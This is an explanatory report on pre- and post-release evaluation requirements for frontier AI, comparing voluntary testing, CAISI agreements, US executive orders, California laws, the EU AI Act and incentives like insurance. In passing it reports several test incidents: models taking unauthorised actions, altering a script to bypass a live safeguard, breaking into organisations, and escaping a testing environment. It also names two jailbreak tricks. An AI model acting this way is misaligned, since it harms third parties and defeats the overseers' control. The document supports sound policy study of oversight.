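# Evaluation requirements for AI systems before and after release: incentives and mandates

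## What an evaluation requirement consists of

An evaluation requirement is a rule that takes some of the testing of AI models out of the developer's discretion. Developers test their models to learn what the models can do, how they behave, and whether their safeguards hold. They do much of this testing themselves, but they also let outsiders test them too. Five large developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements that give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.

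An evaluation requirement for a new frontier model specifies who must test it before release, what they must test for, and what follows from a bad result. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Releasing it means making it available to people outside the company, either through an interface such as a chat service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

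In the summer of 2026, no federal statute specified what American developers had to show about their AI models, or to whom. In June, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a federal directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that two weeks later, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by July, two people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the administration dictated who got access to the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases at all. Developers clearly had to satisfy someone, but the requirements were much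 less clear.

### Four kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. UK AISI tests cyber capabilities with 95 narrow tasks, in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, and with simulations of whole attacks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step break-in to a company's network. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, passed 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks on average and completed the break-in in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

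A separate safeguard test checks whether an ordinary user could get that help out of the model. Testers pose as malicious users and reword a forbidden request, or split it into innocent-looking pieces, to see whether the model's refusals and filters hold. A trick that gets past them is called a jailbreak. In June the administration made fixing one jailbreak the condition for Fable 5's return. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *AI #173* that no such fix was possible, because the skill that lets a model write secure code also lets it find the holes in insecure code, and no filter can separate the two cleanly. If he was right, Anthropic could pass the test only by making the model worse at programming.

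To test a model's own conduct, testers give it an ordinary job, with no malicious user involved, and watch whether it oversteps its instructions. The security company Socket describes one such test in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags for serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, which could add up to many incidents across the number of tasks a popular model handles.

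A human-uplift trial measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers might give one group of biology novices a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same laboratory exercise, and compare how many in each group succeed. Such trials need recruits, a laboratory and time, so they are the hardest kind of evaluation to fit between the end of training and a release date.

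The version of the model that testers use matters for any of these. After OpenAI and Anthropic agents took 19 unauthorised actions in UK cyber tests, Anthropic pointed out that the testers had used its models without their safeguards (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). Such a result is much more informative about the underlying model than about the product a customer buys.

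### From training to withdrawal

Testing can begin during training, on intermediate versions of the model. A developer can also delay the start of training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would move the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and to work on making the model act as people intend. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

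Internal use comes next, when the developer puts the model to work inside the company before (or without) releasing it. A test just before release is too late to prevent harm that starts at this stage. After an incident in its own cyber testing on July 28, UK AISI warned that capable agents in internal research settings may cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope, without any misuse by the public, according to a statement quoted in Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic has since said that it will wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause leaves time to evaluate the model before its internal use spreads.

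In a limited preview, the developer first gives the model to a small group of outsiders. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. The developer can see what real users do with the model while there are still few enough of them to watch.

Most of the argument about pre-release evaluation concerns the moment of release, because that is the developer's last chance to keep the model from the public. Evaluation can continue after release through new tests, monitoring of use and analysis of incidents.

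Developers often retrain a released model, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, and any of these changes can make an earlier evaluation result out of date. A rule therefore needs to define substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new evaluation. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, instead defines an exemption. Its signatories need not engage outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The effect of this exemption depends a good deal on who decides whether two models are similar.

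Withdrawal can be temporary. Two weeks after Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline, the government let it return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. An evaluation can determine the terms of such a return. Withdrawal works only for models that users access through an interface, because once a developer has published a model's weights, copies stay in circulation whatever the developer or a government decides later.

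### The parts of a requirement

An evaluation requirement has six parts. The table below illustrates them with a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. The right-hand column follows the account in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors later split the draft up, so the table shows an example of a design rather than the law.

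| Part | Question it settles | The June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event sets the duty off? | Release of a new model, for disclosure; the passing of six months, for audits |
| Party bound | Who must act? | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models |
| Evaluator | Who does the checking? | The developer assesses risks; licensed independent auditors check that it follows its safety plan |
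| Standard | What counts as good enough? | The developer's own published safety plan |
| Consequence of a bad result | What happens to the model? | The developer discloses the result and the steps it took in response |
| Penalty | What happens to a developer that skips its duties? | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The penalty for skipping a test is easy to confuse with the consequence of failing it. A fine for skipping a test gives the developer a reason to run it, but doesn't determine what happens to a model that fails. According to Broadband Breakfast, the June draft set a heavy fine for non-compliance but required nothing beyond disclosure when a result was alarming. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members that appeared around the start of December 2026, would fill that gap by letting the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous,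 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The standard usually comes from either the developer or the government. California's SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework (its written rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them) legally binding on it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the developer's promises some force, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. Under the SAFE draft, the government would set the standards. Outsiders cannot always read the standard. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

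The evaluator's row mixes two jobs. A test examines the model, while an audit, as used here, examines whether the company follows its safety framework or the law. The auditors in the June draft would have had full access to company records, personnel and systems, but they could still have passed a developer that fully followed a weak plan. Testers mainly need time with the model and sufficient access to it. The EU Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release and, where security allows, a version with minimal guardrails.

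### Disclose, test, hold back

Requirements also differ in how much they demand. The lightest is a duty to disclose, which requires the developer to say what it tested and what it found. A developer that tested little can comply by saying so. SB 53 takes this approach to outside evaluators and, as CSIS notes, only requires a developer to disclose whether it used any.

A duty to test goes further by requiring the developer to run or commission an evaluation. The developer may still release the model, whatever the result.

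The heaviest duty is to hold back release until a condition is met, and its effect depends largely on the condition. A waiting period ends by itself. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up vetting of this kind, for up to 30 days before release, though it is voluntary. An approval, however, may never come. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, another of the bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so an understaffed regulator could keep a harmless model off the market just by being slow. If the condition is a result, such as meeting a published safety standard, the developer at least knows what to work towards, provided that someone can write the standard.

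A developer can take on any of these duties voluntarily. The signatories of a White House AI accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the accord is voluntary, it lacks the sixth part, the penalty.

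### Why a developer may test too little

Developers have their own reasons to test, because a model that misbehaves embarrasses its maker and drives customers away. Companies also sometimes act on safety concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised such concerns. The case for outside pressure is that these private incentives are weaker than the public's interest in careful testing.

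One cause is that much of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic had reported in July, after a review of 141,000 evaluation runs, that Claude had broken into three organisations. The victims had no say in how carefully those tests were set up. Both cases happened during evaluations, so more testing does not necessarily mean more safety.

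Competition also discourages longer testing. Amodei called his six-week delay "substantial" because, he said, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. With leads that short, a developer that spends longer on tests can lose its place to one that does not. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the same reasoning applies to his rivals.

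Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks competition can also encourage safety. He describes recruits choosing the company with the better safety practice and telling the companies they turned down why, after which those companies take an interest in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. One day's trading in a company that went public eleven days earlier proves very little, though the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish caution.

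Pressure from recruits and customers works only on what they can see, and they can see little of the quality of a test. A buyer can quickly compare two models on price and speed, but for safety testing must rely on the developer's own reports, which at Anthropic run to hundreds of pages. In a September essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The other four may have tested without reporting it. Customers had no way to know, so they had no reason to pay more for a careful firm's model.

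These arguments indicate the direction of the likely error but not its size. Delay has a downside for the public too, because the security teams that would use a strong model for defence have to wait along with everyone else.

### Four positions

There are four main positions in the debate, and Congress had enacted none of the rival bills by early December 2026. Supporters of voluntary testing would rely on agreements such as the White House accord and reward developers that test well. Trump called the accord's standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Others want a legal duty to test, publish and submit to outside audit, close to what the FRONTIER Act contained when it was introduced in July, as Saxena (2026) outlines in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A stricter position is that the government should review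 systems before release and be able to block them. Amodei endorsed this in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The fourth position focuses on what happens after release, through monitoring, incident reports and the power to stop a model that proves dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act partly serves this aim by requiring certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, as Benedetto and Lewis (2026) note in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*.

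Few people hold only one of these positions. The business group Leadership Now Project, for instance, wants mandatory incident reporting, a government power to halt dangerous models, and liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers, but it would now also let the government block a dangerous model.

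## The case for voluntary testing backed by incentives

Supporters of voluntary testing can accept that developers may test too little if left alone, but they argue that agreements and rewards would correct this sooner than a legal duty and with less damage to the industry. The Trump administration takes this view. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

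Much of the argument concerns speed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump pulled an earlier draft of the order in May because he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (EDUCAUSE, 2026) records that industry representatives had argued such a long window would slow their releases. Delay also holds up defenders. Companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos have reportedly used it to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that they can repair those flaws before anyone publishes them.

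Test methods also change quickly, so supporters of voluntary testing would rather not write them into law. BSA, a trade group for software companies, warned California's legislators against "prematurely privileging particular methodologies". An agency and a developer can rewrite an agreement in weeks, but a legislature may need years to rewrite a statute. This argument is somewhat weaker if the statute leaves the choice of tests to an agency, though agencies usually have to consult the public before changing a rule.

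The strongest argument for voluntary testing is probably that it can give testers better access. A developer that sees the tester as an inspector has reason to hand over only what the law requires, but if it expects useful feedback, it may offer an unfinished model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, and engineers who can explain odd results. Developers already give the US government models with their safeguards removed, although no law requires them to. That doesn't prove that a mandate would secure less access, because no American agency has had the power to demand it.

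Finally, voluntary testing avoids a licensing queue. Some administration officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. A slow agency of that kind could delay harmless models. The state of the American testing body supports this concern to some extent. White House officials pushed out its appointed director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because of his ties to Anthropic, and the body still has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Making every frontier release wait for such an office would be risky, though relying on its voluntary tests is also a little risky.

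### The CAISI agreements

That body is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements by then to match the current administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

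Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse to write a working cyberattack, and the testers wouldn't learn whether it could. National security officials care about the underlying ability because a user may get around the refusals or a spy may steal the weights. A thorough evaluation also needs the version with safeguards, since that is what customers will use.

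The agreements also provide for testing in classified settings. A private tester can ask a model how to attack a military network, but may be unable to judge whether the answer would work. Government specialists can check the answer against classified information without revealing that information to the developer. CAISI brings in these specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies.

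In return, the developer gets feedback it can act on. CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic patched both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld. This is good evidence that a voluntary test can improve a product, but it's only one case, and the fixes were presumably easy. A developer would find it much harder to act on a finding that meant cancelling a launch.

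CAISI cannot block a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides what to do unless another agency uses its own authority to intervene. Outsiders also see very little of the testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Readers cannot tell from NIST's figure of 40 evaluations how many dangers CAISI found or how many the developers fixed.

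Developers also have commercial reasons to take part. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. A developer gets most of the reputational benefit by joining, whatever the tests find, so that benefit gives it little reason to welcome a harder test.

UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation, because no statute entitles it to their models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the institute deliberately gave unguarded models internet access in the July tests that led to 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Access to unguarded models therefore carries risks, and a tester that asks for it needs to be able to contain the models.

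### Executive Order 14409

The June order created another voluntary route and put the security agencies in charge. It told them to build a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what score qualifies a model as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model in training is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

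In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually place them before public release. The review therefore ends when a limited preview begins. The government sees the model before any outside company does, but the partners' repairs are delayed, so the cut from 90 days to 30 mattered to them too. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

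The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI's agreements also address biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from reading that section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Supporters see this as a guarantee that the 30-day period will not become an FDA-style approval process. But the guarantee is limited, because section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. The government used export controls against Anthropic's models the same month. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model must therefore consider how officials might use what they learn.

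The order gave the agencies 60 days to write the framework that would turn this outline into a procedure. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

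Nolan's sources described some of the framework's contents. It covers closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. One source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model that is close to launch-ready, and a mix of officials rather than one agency will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access to it. Limiting their access would restrict internal use, which most proposals overlook, but it also makes volunteering less attractive to a company that wants to use its new model.

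Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. That excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary American scheme would probably not have reached them anyway. Some American developers of open models fear that customers may prefer closed models whose developers can call them government-approved.

The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". As late as September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

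A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers who knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an adversary could learn which attacks the government fears. That argument does not apply to the procedure, such as who reviews a model and how the government protects the developer's secrets. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official answered only that unclassified material does not have to be shared with everyone.

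Secrecy also weakens the scheme itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold, so they cannot easily plan for a review. Customers cannot reward a company for passing a test whose content and results they never see. Ropes & Gray also expects that voluntary frameworks with many participants will tend to become standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. That prospect is encouraging for people who want more testing but worrying for supporters who value the freedom to decline. The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the scheme if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

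### The White House accord

The September 29 accord commits the companies to more and the government to less. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but are not among the five developers that CSIS lists as having CAISI agreements.

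Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixes any problems found.

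The outside auditor's job is rather narrow. Under the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. If six auditors use six different methods, their reports could be impossible to compare.

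Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Supporters of voluntary testing can add that six companies accepted outside audits in September, while Congress had enacted none of the rival bills by early December. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops, so the accord could serve as a trial of a future mandate, provided that someone publishes the results.

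### Rewards from government

The accord relies on goodwill and reputation. Other voluntary schemes would reward developers for testing with money, customers or legal protection. The details of these schemes matter a great deal, because developers will look for the easiest way to earn the reward.

A government can reward testing most directly through procurement. An agency buys only models that the developer has had tested, and taxpayers bear the burden of higher prices or less choice. The federal government has already used procurement for other ends. A 2025 order told agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). California has a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state, and Ropes & Gray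 thinks such standards can quickly shape what other buyers expect.

A procurement rule doesn't affect a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government. One that does could build a carefully tested version for officials and sell a looser one to everyone else, unless the contract also requires tests of the public model. Buyers can also press developers to weaken their safeguards. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. SecureWorld reports that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

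The main reward in the June order is early access to important customers. The developer submits its model for review and then, with the government's help, provides it to banks, hospitals or utilities before the general release. Those customers get the best tools for repairing their systems, and the developer gets prominent clients and reports from real use. Companies not chosen as partners must wait, and Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which some companies always get the strongest models first. A developer could also propose the partners that will spend the most rather than those that most need protection. Published selection criteria would make this harder, but in August the list of partners was secret, like the rest of the framework.

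Government expertise is a better incentive for full cooperation, because a developer cannot buy an intelligence agency's knowledge of how hostile states attack networks, and it learns more from a thorough test than from a shallow one. But if a developer learns of a flaw, releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the injured person's lawyer will want the written record of that finding. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer less thorough testing. Ropes & Gray raises a similar concern about the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, whose data a court might subpoena.

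With subsidised testing, the public pays for some of the evaluators, computing time and test environments. CAISI already does this to some extent, because its staff are public employees. A subsidy helps small developers most, since a good biology or cyber evaluation costs about as much for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000. Developers could exploit the subsidy by substituting free public tests for ones they would otherwise have run themselves. The government could require developers to complete their own tests first, but it would then have to judge whether those tests were any good. A subsidy also doesn't reduce delay, which may cost more than the test.

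### Protection from lawsuits

A safe harbour is legal protection that a company earns by meeting a stated standard. Here, a developer that has its model certified becomes harder to sue if the model later harms someone. The protection costs the state very little, but people injured by the model lose some or all of their claim to compensation.

California nearly created such a protection. As proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defence, which means it could defeat the claim by proving that it held one, except in claims of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

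Legislative staff were sceptical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) argued that immunity removes a reason to be careful and forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also explained how the certifiers might come to serve the industry. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Applicants would have audited their own independence, and the Attorney General could not have modified their plans. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys, which usually take opposite sides on liability, both opposed the bill.

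Later versions of the bill weakened this protection. By May 2025, certification would only have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later amendment deleted the presumption too, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

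SB 813 no longer contained a safe harbour, its main reward for voluntary audits, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The final text, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), provides that an audit done to the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court that it had an audit, and the court decides how much weight to give that fact. The law does not require anyone to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

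### Certificates for buyers

SB 813 lets California designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risks as independent verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on January 1. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria, so there may be no designated organisations for some time.

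Reports from outside assessors could help customers who cannot judge a developer's own safety claims. The developer pays for the assessment and hopes to recover the money from buyers who prefer a verified model. This would reward careful companies through the market, without any legal protection or public contract.

The weak point is that developers choose and pay their own assessors, so if several organisations compete for the work, a developer can pick the most lenient. SB 813 tries to prevent this by requiring assessors to charge reasonable market rates and banning payments that depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular verdict, but an assessor can still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

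A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering. Auditors may not perform an audit if they have a conflict of interest, members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender and refer the case to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so an auditor could impress the company while auditing it and join soon after signing the report.

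Registration fees go into a fund for running the scheme. The agency estimated its annual cost at $5 million to $10 million under the July 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

To reward more than the minimum, a certificate also has to distinguish good testing from adequate testing. One earlier version of SB 813 would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer could have advertised the higher grade. The signed law contains neither standard and leaves any grading to the assessors.

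### Insurance, and a worked example

An insurer that covers AI developers against lawsuits can offer lower premiums to those that test well, because it expects to pay fewer claims. The insurer will lose money if it accepts a bad test, so it has a reason to judge the tests carefully, and no government has to define a good one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the different rewards compare. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing an accident in its first year, and the accident would do $1 billion of harm. An extra evaluation would find a flaw, and fixing it would cut the chance to 1%. The evaluation would cost $5 million, of which $2 million pays evaluators and $3 million is profit lost to a week's delay.

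The evaluation is worthwhile for society because it costs $5 million and reduces expected harm by $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million. But the developer would probably not have to pay for all the harm, because some victims will never sue and others will fail to prove fault. If it expects to pay for 30% of the harm, the evaluation saves it only $3 million, so it releases the model without the evaluation.

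More generally, let *H* be the harm from an accident and *C* the cost of the evaluation. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the chance of an accident without and with it, and *s₀* and *s₁* the share of the harm that the developer would pay in each case. The evaluation pays for the developer when

(*p₀s₀* − *p₁s₁*) × *H* > *C*.

A safe harbour lowers *s₁*, the share that a developer pays after testing. Insurance does not change the shares but turns the expected payments into a yearly premium. If the insurer adds 25% to expected claims for its expenses and profit, the premium at a share of 30% is $7.5 million without the evaluation and $3.75 million with it. The discount of $3.75 million is less than the evaluation's $5 million cost.

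| Arrangement | Share of harm the developer pays, without and with the test | Saving from the test | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 30%, 30% | $3 million | No |
| Insurance discount | 30%, 30% | $3.75 million | No |
| Insurance discount under stricter liability | 50%, 50% | $6.25 million | Yes |
| Audit counts as evidence, as in the signed SB 813 | 30%, 25% | $3.5 million | No |
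| Presumption of reasonable care | 30%, 15% | $4.5 million | No |
| Full protection | 30%, 0% | $6 million | Yes |

The effects of the signed law and the presumption on a developer's share of the harm are guesses. With these numbers, an insurance discount makes the evaluation worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay for at least 40% of the harm. An insurer can pass on only what the law would have made its client pay, so insurance is of little use without reasonably strict liability. Without any other reward, a subsidy covering the $2 million for evaluators would only let the developer break even, because the delay would still cost it $3 million.

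Full protection succeeds where the ordinary discount fails, but partly at the victims' expense. Before the evaluation, victims could expect $14 million of uncompensated losses. With the evaluation and full protection, they receive no compensation, but their expected losses fall to $10 million, so they are better off as a group. Now suppose the developer finds a lax certifier that charges $500,000, causes no delay and finds nothing. The developer still avoids $6 million of expected payments and gains $5.5 million overall, compared with $1 million if it pays for the real evaluation. The victims' uncompensated losses rise to $20 million. A safe harbour of this kind would reward developers more for the useless test than for the real evaluation unless the state policed the certifiers closely.

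An insurer has no such reason to accept the lax certificate, because the chance of an accident would still be 2% and it would be giving a discount without any reduction in risk. But insurers would find it hard to estimate these percentages, because serious AI accidents are rare and models change every few months. They may fall back on a checklist that developers can learn to satisfy. Very rich developers might also decide to cover their own losses.

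The largest accidents are the hardest to insure. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, provided the developer would owe at least $500 million in both cases. The premium would then give the developer no extra reason to test for the larger disaster.

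## The case for a legal duty to test, publish and be audited

Supporters of a legal duty want developers to test well even when no reward makes it worthwhile. Under their approach, the developer still runs the tests and decides whether to release the model, but the law requires the developer to publish the rules it will follow, keep to them, report the results truthfully and let outsiders check its work.

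This gives the government a job it can do with fairly few specialists. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results is closer to ordinary auditing than judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, which takes rare expertise and weeks of access. The developer keeps that harder job because it knows the model best, and no release has to wait for government approval. BSA's objection to writing particular test methods into law is also much weaker here, because the methods are in the developer's framework, which the developer can update when better ones appear.

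A legal duty also makes it harder for companies to leave results out of their safety reports. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic chooses what its reports include. If a statute lists what a report must cover, a company that omits an awkward result breaks the law, and readers can compare two companies on the same points. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for disclosure in July, after an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. She called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

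A legal duty to test, publish and be audited binds companies that would never volunteer, but some of the largest developers seem comfortable with it. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already support. The developers may prefer these duties to needing government approval.

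### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct duty to test. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the largest models. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers it runs on. A developer that tested too little would breach Article 55 even if it disclosed how little it had done. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to start enforcing the duties in August 2026.

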